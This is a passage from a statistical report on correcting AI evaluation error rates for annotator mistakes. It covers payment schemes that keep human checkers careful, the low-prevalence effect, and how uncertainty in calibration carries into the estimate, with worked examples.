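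The evaluator can learn something about r without any known answers. The upper limit that the flagged share sets on the false-alarm rate also holds within any group of items, so the evaluator can apply it to the answers that are least likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the model was confident about 800 posts and wrong on 10 of them. A blind annotator who is 80% accurate would disagree with about 21% of these answers. A checker with the same catch rate would change 1% of them if it had no false alarms, and 3% if its false-alarm rate were 2%. This limits the false-alarm rate only on easy posts, and the rate may be higher on hard ones.

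Another quick check is to have an expert review the annotator's changes. In the example with a 2% false-alarm rate, the expert would look at 59 answers instead of 1,000 and find that 19 of the changes were needless. Dividing the remaining 40 by the catch rate q gives the right total of 50 errors, whatever the false-alarm rate. The evaluator still needs to know q, because the review does not cover the errors the annotator accepted.

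Evaluators can also collect blind and checked labels for the same items from different people, as Schroeder and colleagues did for their 200 excerpts. A majority of the blind annotators chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81–87% for annotators who had seen the suggestions. One theme, about basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. With differences this large, one set of error rates cannot describe both groups. The differences do not show which group was right, because seeing a suggestion can remind people of a theme they had overlooked but can also lead them to choose one that does not apply. Separating these effects requires trusted answers for at least some items, which was not possible for such a subjective task.

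If the items do have true answers, the two sets of labels can be used to test the formulas, because each set, corrected with its own formula, should give the same error rate. In the running case, 230 blind disagreements and 40 checked changes both give 5%. Using the wrong formula on either set would produce a gap of more than 20 points, which would be easy to detect with 1,000 items. A 2% false-alarm rate among the checkers would probably go undetected, because it shifts the estimate by 2.4 points, which is about the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

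Comparing the labels item by item is more sensitive. A checker's change is probably a false alarm if several blind annotators agreed with the original answer, and an accepted answer is probably a miss if most of them disagreed with it. An expert can then review just these items, but this won't find errors that both the checkers and the blind annotators missed.

Having one person label blind and then check the model's output is cheaper than using two people, but the check then differs from one by someone who sees the model's answer first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgements. This kept the model from influencing the blind labels, and its output sometimes revealed examples that people had overlooked. But people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change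 it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when the researchers had planted an error, although they recognised planted errors much more often than that. Revisions made in this order are therefore a poor guide to the catch rate or false-alarm rate of someone who sees the model's answer first.

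## How does accuracy depend on the annotator's effort?

The corrections so far treat the catch rate q and the label accuracy a as fixed numbers. Both depend on how carefully the annotator works, and careful work takes time. Yin and colleagues therefore write the catch rate as a function of effort, q(e), where e runs from 0 (accepting every model answer unread) to 1 (checking as thoroughly as possible).

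### Choosing how hard to check

In this model, more effort always raises the catch rate, but by less and less, and each further bit of effort costs the annotator at least as much as the last. The annotator chooses the effort that maximises

expected value of the pay − c(e),

where c(e) is the cost of the effort. At the best choice, a little more effort would bring in exactly as much as it costs.

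In their simulations, Yin and colleagues set the share of errors an annotator catches at effort e to q(e) = e, and the annotator's cost to c(e) = e²/2. If the cost is in dollars per answer, catching 80% of errors costs the annotator 32 cents and catching all of them costs 50 cents. They assume that full effort catches every error, which is optimistic when errors take expertise to recognise, because more effort doesn't help someone who does not understand the rule.

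Blind labelling needs a different curve, because an annotator who makes no effort has no model answer to copy. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) sets the accuracy of yes/no labels at one half for no effort, the accuracy of guessing, and at each annotator's own maximum for full effort.

### Why paying for correct answers stops working

Suppose the evaluator pays an amount R for each final label that is correct. Labels made by checking have an accuracy of 1 − p(1 − q), so the expected pay is R(1 − p(1 − q(e))). For an annotator who is indifferent to risk, the best effort satisfies

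Rpq′(e) = c′(e),

where the prime marks a rate of change. The p on the left is the source of the trouble, because checking earns money only when the model is wrong. In the example the condition becomes e = Rp, so an effort of 0.8 requires R = 0.8/p.

| True error rate | Pay needed per correct label | Yin and colleagues' lower bound for other rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 | $0.48 |
| 1% | $80 | $0.74 |
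| 0.1% | $800 | $1.11 |

With a true error rate of 1%, the evaluator pays almost $80 per label for 32 cents' worth of effort, because an annotator who read nothing would still collect 99% of that money. Checking a random sample of labels does not reduce the cost, since the reward for each checked label has to rise in proportion. Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay grows at least as fast as 1/p under any scheme in which pay is linear in the number of correct labels.

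For other payment rules, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, they prove a weaker bound that grows with log(1/p). When nearly all the labels are correct, effort hardly changes the share that is correct, so pay has to rise very steeply with that share to motivate effort. The required slope is a constant divided by the share of wrong labels, and integrating it as that share shrinks gives the logarithm. In the example, each tenfold fall in the model's error rate adds only 37 cents to the bound, so the "collapse" may be much milder than the 1/p result suggests.

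Both bounds assume that pay is never negative. Fining the annotator $0.80/p for each wrong label would give the same incentive as the reward, and the expected fine would be 16 cents per label at any error rate. But when p is 0.001, the fine for a single mistake would be $800, and few annotators would accept a job on those terms.

The proof of the logarithmic bound also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An evaluator who knows the error rate can pay less. If it is 1%, a bonus of $97.50 for getting all the labels in a batch of 100 right makes an effort of 0.8 optimal for the annotator, at an expected cost of about 80 cents per label. If it is 0.1%, a bonus about ten times as large for a batch of 1,000 also costs about 80 cents per label, which is below the $1.11 in the table. However, the evaluator needs the true answers for whole batches and needs to know p, the quantity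 to be estimated. If the model's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% without the evaluator noticing, the annotator's optimal effort under the old bonus would be only about 0.09.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the problem the human–AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may rationally respond by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may also prefer an AI that fails predictably, so that people know where to look.

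Blind labelling avoids this problem. The best effort then satisfies Ra′(e) = c′(e), which does not contain p, so a better model gives the annotator no reason to work less. But a rare class causes a similar problem. If only 1% of posts break the rules, someone who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment scheme for this situation that doesn't need known answers. It pays two annotators according to how often they agree, minus how often they would agree by chance given how often each says "yes". In the running case, two careful blind annotators with an accuracy of 90% agree on 82% of the posts, compared with 55% by chance, and earn a score of 0.27. Two annotators who always say "no" earn zero. If both annotators could see the model's answers, the scheme would reward copying more than careful work. Annotators who copied the model would agree on every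 post, compared with 57% by chance, and earn 0.43.

### Paying for planted errors

The sentinel scheme of Yin and colleagues pays a bonus b whenever the annotator corrects an error that the evaluator planted. If a share ρ of the tasks are sentinels and the annotator cannot tell which, effort on any task earns the bonus with probability ρq(e). The best effort then satisfies

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is how much the annotator values the bonus. The model's error rate has dropped out.

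In the example, a risk-neutral annotator's best effort is e = ρb. If one task in five is a sentinel and the annotator earns $4 for each one corrected, the effort is 0.8. The expected bonus is 0.2 × $4 × 0.8 = 64 cents per task, whether the model is wrong 5% of the time or 0.1%.

Planting one error in every twenty tasks and paying $16 gives the same effort at the same expected cost. Annotators who dislike risk would respond less well to rare, large bonuses. If they valued money at its square root, getting the same effort would take a bonus of $16 with one sentinel in five and $256 with one in twenty. But every sentinel uses up a task that could have produced an ordinary label. With a $4 bonus, a flat fee of $1 per task and sentinels that cost little to make, Yin and colleagues' formula puts the best share of sentinels at 19.5%. If the share is fixed and the evaluator can choose the bonus,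 Yin and colleagues find that the evaluator does best by spending as much on bonuses as on flat fees, provided this does not call for more than full effort.

The scheme weakens if annotators learn to recognise sentinels. Suppose they can spot half of them at a glance. A task that does not look like a sentinel then has a 0.1/0.9, or 11%, chance of being one, and the annotator's optimal effort on it falls from 0.8 to 0.44. If they can spot every sentinel, they have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues recommend using the model's real past mistakes as sentinels, because these have no telltale features. They also argue that a planted error need not look natural if finding it still requires a full check, as in proofreading.

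They simulated partial recognition by setting the annotator's belief that an ordinary task is a sentinel to 0.8ρ. With one sentinel in five tasks, this corresponds to recognising about a quarter of the sentinels. Their method still gave narrower intervals than the baselines, but its advantage shrank. Recognition would also bias the results of an evaluator who did not know about it. With a $4 bonus, the annotator would catch 64% of the errors on ordinary tasks but about 73% of those on sentinels, because they would correct every sentinel they recognised.

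### Time, workload, fatigue and pay

Time limits show how accuracy depends on effort. On the crowd-work site Clickworker, workers given one second for a simple task got it wrong or failed to finish 95% of the time, compared with 10% for workers given about 2.5 seconds. More time does not always help. Workers with no limit took 10.9 seconds to find a spelling error in a sentence, but 5.5 seconds was enough for a low error rate.

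These curves are S-shaped. Effort adds little accuracy until the annotator makes enough of it to do the task at all, whereas Yin and colleagues assume that the first bit of effort adds the most. With an S-shaped curve, a small cut in pay can move the annotator's best choice from adequate checking to none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives similar jumps from a model in which a worker who finds an AI error has to redo the task. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly switch the worker between doing the task alone, delegating it and checking the result, and delegating without checking.

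Annotators can also become less accurate when each item takes more work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, describes a study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in photographs containing up to 14 faces. As the number of faces increased, the boxes became less accurate and workers missed more faces. Inserting photographs with known answers and showing workers how they had done improved quality, whereas paying by the face, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting the task up and having workers improve on each other's boxes did not. The best version tested workers both at the start and throughout, with warnings and bonuses based on the results, and made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than the baseline.

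Evidence on pay in general is mixed. Hettiachchi and colleagues' review describes early studies in which higher pay did not improve quality, and later ones in which it did because extra time or effort led to better work on those tasks. This fits the model, in which pay can help only where more effort raises accuracy. One of the later studies found that pay affected moderately engaged workers but not those who were very engaged or not engaged at all.

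*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) looked for fatigue in about 1.04 million answers to questions about street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being. The 94 professional annotators spent less than a second per question on average and disagreed with the majority 4.2% of the time. In a curve fitted to the data, the odds of disagreeing fell by about 40% over the first 1.6 hours of continuous work, returned to their starting level after about 3.2 hours and were nearly twice that level after four.

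In a second dataset, with 18 annotators and about 176,000 answers, Liao and colleagues found no significant effect of working time after allowing for differences between annotators and between images. Those differences were large in both datasets. In the first, an annotator one standard deviation worse than average had 3.3 times the odds of disagreeing with the majority, a bigger effect than four hours of work. The study measured disagreement with the majority rather than with the truth, so it did not count errors that most annotators shared.

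### Do people miss more when errors are rare?

An annotator's catch rate could fall as the model improves and its errors become rarer, even if the pay scheme were perfect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect in baggage screening, driving hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions.

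Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change detectably. The estimated shift is probably too large, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

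An annotator who demands more evidence before flagging an answer lowers both q and r. This is a problem for calibration sets in which half the items are errors. Suppose an annotator misses 7% of errors and wrongly flags 7% of right answers on such a set. The annotator then labels a set in which only 1% of answers are wrong, and misses 30% of the errors. If the annotator's ability hasn't changed, the standard model of such decisions puts the false-alarm rate at about 0.8%, so the annotator would flag about 1.5% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the rates from the calibration set, would then give an error rate of −6.5%, even though the formula is right and the rates were correct when the evaluator measured them.

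The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after each image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people who got no feedback shifted the opposite way, including more items in a category as it became rarer. Annotators seldom learn whether each label was right, so when model errors are rare, they might miss fewer of them and raise more false alarms. Almost all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, so it may not apply to people checking a model's written answers.

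Accuracy also depends on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An annotator who catches most of a model's usual mistakes may therefore still miss many of the unusual ones.

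Rewards only partly offset the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but rarity had more influence than reward when the two conflicted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms.

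Sentinel tasks make errors more frequent in a similar way, so they might raise the catch rate even without a bonus. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with students who searched for letters in return for course credit. In one experiment, each student looked for a T among Ls and an O among Qs, and each target appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a target raised the detection rate in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

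Detection improved mostly for the letter that the added displays usually contained, rising from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. If the same holds for model errors, planting one kind of mistake teaches annotators to look for that kind, and their catch rate on sentinels will overstate how often they catch other kinds.

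Planted targets may also be a poor substitute for a second reader. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### What a wrong value does to the estimate

If effort changes without the evaluator noticing, the correction uses the wrong q or a. For labels made by checking, with no false alarms, the annotator changes a share q_true × p of the answers. Dividing by the assumed value gives

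estimate = p × q_true / q_assumed.

If the evaluator assumes 0.8 and the truth is 0.7, a true error rate of 5% becomes 4.4%.

For blind labels, the disagreement rate is (1 − a_true) + (2a_true − 1)p. Putting this into the symmetric-noise correction with the assumed accuracy and subtracting p gives

error = (a_assumed − a_true)(1 − 2p) / (2a_assumed − 1).

The same mistake now adds 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 15 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 5% to 20%. The next table shows the estimates for other error rates when the evaluator assumes an accuracy of 0.8.

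| True error rate | Checked labels, true q = 0.7 | Checked labels, true q = 0.9 | Blind labels, true a = 0.7 | Blind labels, true a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 17.3% | −15.3% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 20.0% | −10.0% |
| 30% | 26.3% | 33.8% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The estimate is off by the same proportion at every error rate when labels are checked, but with blind labels it is off by the largest absolute amount for the best models, as it is with any wrong false-alarm rate.

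In the running case, the mean label is less sensitive. If q is 0.7 rather than 0.8, the estimate from checked labels is 0.301 instead of 0.300, because the model's own average was already close. If a is 0.7 rather than 0.8, the estimate from blind labels is 0.367.

A proportional error distorts comparisons between models unless it is the same for each of them. Suppose the evaluator pays $16 per correct label, as in the first row of the payment table, and the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The annotator's best effort falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and the share of answers changed falls from 4% to 0.16%. Dividing both shares by 0.8 gives estimated error rates of 5% and 0.2%. The second estimate is wrong but looks plausible, and it makes a fivefold improvement look like a 25-fold one.

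Yin and colleagues tested what happens when the evaluator misjudges how annotators respond to pay. In each simulated study, they drew a number k between 0.25 and 0.75 and set the annotator's effort to k times what the evaluator had planned for. The payments and sampling probabilities still followed the plan. Their method again gave narrower intervals for Biden's approval than baselines that ignore incentives.

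The description of the test does not specify which catch rate the estimator divided by, and the meaning of the result depends on this. If the estimator used the true rate, the test shows that the method remains precise when annotators work less hard than planned, but not that it tolerates a wrong q. If it used the planned rate, the estimate of the mean label would move only a fraction k of the way from the model's average to the truth, or half the way on average. An estimate of the model's error rate would also be half the true value on average, 2.5% instead of 5%.

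Even then, the bias might not show in the approval figures. If the model's average were two points from the truth, the typical bias would be one point, and a 90% interval of plus or minus four points would still contain the true value about 87% of the time. Narrow intervals would not reveal the problem either. A more demanding test would estimate the model's error rate and divide by the planned catch rate, because the result would then show the full effect of the mistake.

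## How are error rates measured, and how uncertain does that make the result?

Yin and colleagues assume that the evaluator already knows how the catch rate depends on effort, and leave learning that relationship to future work. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the catch rate q, the false-alarm rate r or the label accuracy a. The data can come from items with known answers, from an expert's review of ordinary work, or from several people labelling the same items. Any bias or uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the corrected error rate.

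### Items with known answers

The most direct method is to mix items with known answers into the annotator's ordinary work. If annotators label without seeing the model's answer, the share of these items they get right estimates a. If they check a model's answers, the evaluator needs sentinels to estimate q and answers known to be right to estimate r.

The result depends on which errors the evaluator plants. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off the right score, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Their false-alarm rate was 10%, so the Rogan–Gladen divisor q − r would be 0.19 for the smallest errors and 0.45 for the largest. The same flags would then give error rates that differ by a factor of 2.4, depending on which divisor is used.

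Using the model's real past mistakes as sentinels avoids artificial errors but introduces a selection effect. Yin and colleagues describe these as mistakes that human annotators had corrected, so someone had already caught each one. In the earlier example, an annotator caught 90% of obvious errors and 50% of equally common subtle ones, or 70% on average. Obvious errors then make up 64% of those caught, so a second annotator of equal skill would catch 76% of these sentinels, compared with 70% of all errors. An evaluator can avoid this bias by taking sentinels from errors that an expert found in a random sample of answers.

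Test items also need answers that nobody disputes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends test items that look like the rest of the work and have highly certain answers. Annotators in the study chose the better of two AI responses, and the researchers picked test pairs on which a model trained to predict human preferences was most confident. Such items are good for spotting inattentive annotators but less suitable for measuring accuracy. Items with certain answers are usually easy, so a score on them will overstate the annotator's accuracy on the rest.

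Annotators may also behave differently on test items that they recognise. In an experiment with 90 annotators, the same researchers compared their realistic test items with ones containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The gap in accuracy on ordinary items between annotators who passed every test item and those who failed at least one was larger with the realistic tests. An annotator can easily follow an explicit instruction and guess at everything else.

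Annotators who recognise some sentinels catch a larger share of sentinels than of ordinary errors, as the earlier bonus example showed. Adding more sentinels of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty interval around the catch rate without correcting the overestimate.

### Expert review and repeated items

An expert who reviews a random sample of an annotator's ordinary work sees the real mix of errors, and the annotator cannot prepare for the review. This measures r efficiently, since about 95 of every 100 random answers from the model in the running case are right. Measuring q this way is slow, because the expert would have to review about 2,000 answers to find 100 model errors, whereas 100 sentinels provide that many immediately.

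The expert's mistakes can also distort the estimate. If an annotator is 80% accurate and the expert is 95% accurate, with independent mistakes on yes/no questions, they agree on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of items. Suppose this 77% is taken as the annotator's accuracy and used to correct the 23% disagreement rate in the running case. The estimated error rate is then (0.23 − 0.23) / 0.54 = 0, instead of the true 5%.

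When reasonable people differ over the answer, an annotator's disagreement with an expert is even weaker evidence of poor work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on some items. For three of four datasets of human preferences, the expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth required far fewer because one response was usually clearly better than the other.

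One proposal is to give annotators some items twice and check how often their two labels match. If an annotator works carefully on a share η of the items and guesses on the rest, and careful work always leads to the same answer, the two labels match with probability (1 + η)/2. This method needs no expert, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. The annotator in Guo's audit gave the same answer both times on all 12 repeated images that they could decide, yet missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on the control images.

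### Agreement between two annotators

Two people who label the same items blind can reveal their accuracy without any known answers, provided that their mistakes are independent. Suppose both have accuracy a and symmetric noise. On a yes/no question they agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = a² + (1 − a)².

Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 gives 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)², and therefore

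a = ½(1 + √(2A − 1)).

If the two annotators agree on 68% of the items, their accuracy is a = (1 + √0.36)/2 = 0.8. An accuracy of 0.2 would produce the same agreement, so the evaluator also has to assume that the annotators do better than chance. With 1,000 items labelled twice, the standard error of a is about 1.2 percentage points. In the running example, that alone adds 1.8 points of uncertainty to the corrected error rate.

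Shared mistakes make the estimate of a too high, because two people who make the same mistake agree. Suppose each annotator is still 80% accurate, but some posts confuse them both, so both are wrong on 10% of the posts instead of the 4% expected by chance. Each is wrong alone on another 10%, so they agree on 80%. The formula gives an accuracy of 89%. Applying that figure to the 23% disagreement rate in the running case gives an error rate of 15%, three times the true rate.

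Comparing each annotator with the majority has a similar problem, even if all mistakes are independent, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. If three annotators are each 80% accurate, each agrees with the majority on 84% of items. Using 84% as the accuracy would give an error rate of about 10% in the running case.

If two people independently check the same model answers and raise no false alarms, comparing the errors they catch gives an estimate of their catch rates. In the running case, the first checker has q = 0.8 and catches 40 errors. The second is equally good and also catches 40, including 32 of the first checker's. The second checker's estimated catch rate is therefore 32/40 = 0.8, and dividing that checker's 40 catches by 0.8 gives all 50 errors. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals they catch again.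 The estimated catch rate is too high when some errors are harder to catch than others, because it is based only on errors the first checker caught, which tend to be easier. Estimates based on past mistakes are too high for the same reason, and in the earlier example with obvious and subtle errors, both methods give 76% instead of 70%.

### Dawid and Skene's model

A third annotator makes it possible to drop the assumption that everyone is equally accurate. Under symmetric noise, two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂ have an agreement rate A₁₂ that satisfies 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). Three annotators give three such equations, so

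(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first annotator is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate.

Dawid and Skene published a more general model in 1979. It gives each annotator a separate confusion matrix, and it treats the true label of each item as unknown. For yes/no questions, let u be the probability that an annotator says "yes" when the truth is "yes", and v the probability when the truth is "no". The probability that all three annotators say "yes" is then

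θu₁u₂u₃ + (1 − θ)v₁v₂v₃,

where θ is the share of items whose true label is "yes". The other seven patterns of answers have similar formulas. Evaluators usually fit the model with an algorithm called expectation–maximisation:

1. Start with a guess at each true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate θ and every annotator's u and v as if the current guesses were true.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item's true label is "yes", which gives more weight to reliable annotators.
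4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as the new guesses, until the results stop changing.

Three annotators produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers for the model's seven unknowns (θ and three pairs of error rates). Two annotators supply only three numbers for five unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives conditions under which the data determine the unknowns. Three annotators are enough if each one's answers carry some information about the truth. Two are enough if the evaluator can divide the items into two groups that have different shares of true "yes" labels but the same annotator error rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. The estimates become unstable if the two shares are nearly equal.

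So the model can recover every annotator's error rates and the mean label without a single trusted answer. But it relies on three assumptions:

- Given the true label, the annotators' mistakes are independent.
- Each annotator's error rates are the same for all items with the same true label.
- The evaluator knows which of the two hidden groups is "yes", for example because one annotator is known to do better than chance. Otherwise, swapping the groups fits the data equally well.

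Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. If all the annotators misread a rule in the same way, the model will count their shared reading as correct. The assumption is also unsuitable for labels made by checking, because all the checkers start from the same model answer. In the running example, each checker with q = 0.8 leaves a wrong label on 1% of the posts. Two such checkers leave the same wrong label on 0.2% of the posts, 20 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

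Hanada and Futami tested the approach on photographs that three people each had labelled, with the labels reduced to animal or vehicle. They measured how well a classifier's stated probabilities matched the true frequencies. Adjusting the classifier to fit the average human label improved its score against those labels but worsened its score against the reference labels. The corrected measure detected this deterioration using only the human labels. This is encouraging, although telling animals from vehicles is much easier than most judgements about a model's answers.

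### How uncertainty in the rates enters the result

In the simplest case, the annotator raises no false alarms and the error rate is the flagged share F divided by q. Suppose the checker catches 80 of 100 sentinels. The estimated catch rate is 0.80 with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 5% of its value. When one estimate is divided by another, independent one, the squares of their relative standard errors approximately add up:

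(relative error of p)² ≈ (1 − F)/(nF) + (1 − q)/(mq),

where n is the number of ordinary answers and m the number of sentinels. With 1,000 answers and a flagged share of 4%, the relative errors are 15.5% for the flags and 5% for the catch rate, or 16.3% combined. The standard error of the 5% error rate rises only from 0.77 to 0.81 percentage points. With 100,000 answers, it would be 0.08 points if q were known but is 0.26 points with 100 sentinels. More ordinary labels cannot bring it below 0.25.

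The Rogan–Gladen correction has three estimated inputs. The delta method approximates the effect of each by multiplying its variance by the square of the slope, meaning how fast the result changes with that input. For p = (F − r)/(q − r), the slopes are

- 1/(q − r) for the flagged share,
- −p/(q − r) for the catch rate,
- −(1 − p)/(q − r) for the false-alarm rate.

If the inputs come from separate samples, the variances add up to

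variance = [F(1 − F)/n + p²q(1 − q)/m_wrong + (1 − p)²r(1 − r)/m_right] / (q − r)²,

where m_wrong and m_right are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. The next table applies this to an annotator with q = 0.8 and r = 0.04 and a true error rate of 5%.

| Ordinary answers | Calibration items | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none needed, rates known | 1.1 |
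| 1,000 | 100 wrong, 100 right | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 100 wrong, 100 right | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 wrong, 168 right | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 wrong, 1,000 right | 1.4 |

In the second row, the false-alarm rate accounts for 82% of the variance and the catch rate for 1%. The slopes explain this, since p is 0.05 and 1 − p is 0.95. If evaluators of a good model use the whole calibration budget on sentinels, they therefore measure the less important rate, unless they have good reason to believe that r is zero.

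### Intervals that allow for calibration

Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this variance. To adjust for small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the calibration counts for each rate. An annotator who raised no false alarms on 15 right answers then has an estimated r of 1/17, or 6%, instead of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

They tested the interval on the simulated AI judge described earlier, with q = 0.70 and r = 0.10, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items split equally between right and wrong responses. Over 10,000 repetitions at each level of true accuracy, the interval contained the truth close to 95% of the time. But it can be wide. At a true accuracy of 90%, the formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the interval runs roughly from 80% to 100%. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred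 each of six chatbots, the intervals contained the true figure 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

The simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets. The simulation therefore confirms that the interval correctly accounts for limited calibration data, but it does not test whether measured error rates also apply to new items.

Choosing the calibration items well makes the interval shorter. In this report's notation, the rule of Lee and colleagues is

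m_wrong / m_right ≈ F/(1 − F) × √((1 − q)/r).

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, such as ten items of each kind, to roughly estimate q and r, and then uses the rule to divide the rest of the budget. For the annotator in the table, the ratio is 0.085 × 2.24 = 0.19, or 32 wrong and 168 right answers out of 200. This split reduces the standard error from 2.7 to 2.2 points without more labels. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges, and its advantage over an equal split is largest when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

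### An audit with 30 control images

Having few controls makes the corrected result uncertain. In Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard, the corrected share of wrong labels was 57%, based on the annotator catching 10 of 14 wrong control labels. Had the annotator caught 12, the corrected share would have been about 48%, and with 8 it would have been 72%.

The published interval, 40% to 90%, assumes a false-alarm rate of exactly zero. Lee and colleagues' interval method, which allows for some false alarms, gives about 35% to 85% on the same counts. The controls may also have been unusually clear, since Guo chose images on which two earlier relabellings agreed. If so, the annotator's real catch rate was lower than 71% and the corrected share is too low.

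A second calibration in the audit was much less stable. Two AI models judged a sample of 600 images from ImageNet-A, another set of images that classifiers get wrong, and both called the label wrong for 4% of them. Measured against the human annotator's labels, they had caught only one of 14 wrong labels and wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the right ones. The divisor q − r was therefore about 0.06, and the correction raised the estimate from 4% to 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%. If the models had caught one more wrong label, the estimate would have been 19%. Guo called the 43% unstable and reported the annotator's direct figure of 10% instead.

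Guo also corrected the AI judges' verdicts on 323 ImageNet-Hard images, 32.4% of which were known to have wrong labels. Using error rates measured on a random set of ImageNet images gave an estimate of exactly 32.4%, but using rates measured on two sets of images that classifiers had failed on gave 5.8% and 14.1%. An interval based only on the size of the calibration set would not reflect this kind of mismatch.

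### Reporting a range when the rates are only roughly known

Sometimes an evaluator has no calibration data and can only say that each rate lies between two limits, perhaps because similar projects found values in that range. The corrected error rate falls as either q or r rises, provided that the flagged share lies between r and q. Its extremes therefore come from opposite ends of the limits:

lowest p = (F − highest r) / (highest q − highest r),

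highest p = (F − lowest r) / (lowest q − lowest r).

Suppose the flagged share is 7.8%, q is between 0.7 and 0.9, and r is between 0.02 and 0.06. The error rate is then between 0.018/0.84 = 2.1% and 0.058/0.68 = 8.5%. If r were known to be 0.04, the range would shrink to 4.4–5.8%. If q were known to be 0.8 instead, the range would still be 2.4–7.4%, so measuring r would narrow it much more than measuring q.

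This range leaves out sampling error. To include it, the evaluator can put the lower end of the 95% interval for the flagged share into the first formula and the upper end into the second. With 1,000 answers, that interval runs from 6.1% to 9.5%, and the range for the error rate widens to between almost zero and 11%. If the limits on q and r are right, this wider range will contain the true error rate at least 95% of the time.

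The same approach works when an annotator cannot tell whether a label is right. The annotator in Guo's audit marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear and judged 14 of the other 140 labels wrong. Leaving out the unclear images gives an error rate of 10%. Counting all their labels as right gives 7%, and counting them all as wrong gives 37%.

Comparisons between models can be much more precise than the separate ranges suggest. If the same annotator flags 7.8% of one model's answers and 4.8% of another's, and q and r are the same for both models, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the numerator and the difference between their error rates is 3 points divided by q − r. With the limits above, q − r is between 0.64 and 0.88. Ignoring sampling error, the first model's error rate is therefore 3.4 to 4.7 points higher, even though its own rate could be from 2.1% to 8.5%.

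## When do error rates vary with the item or with the model being judged?

Every correction so far assumes that the chance of a labeller flagging an answer depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how hard the item is or which model wrote the answer. The earlier example with obvious and subtle errors showed that average error rates are misleading when a new model's mistakes are harder to spot than those in the calibration set.

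### Easy and hard items

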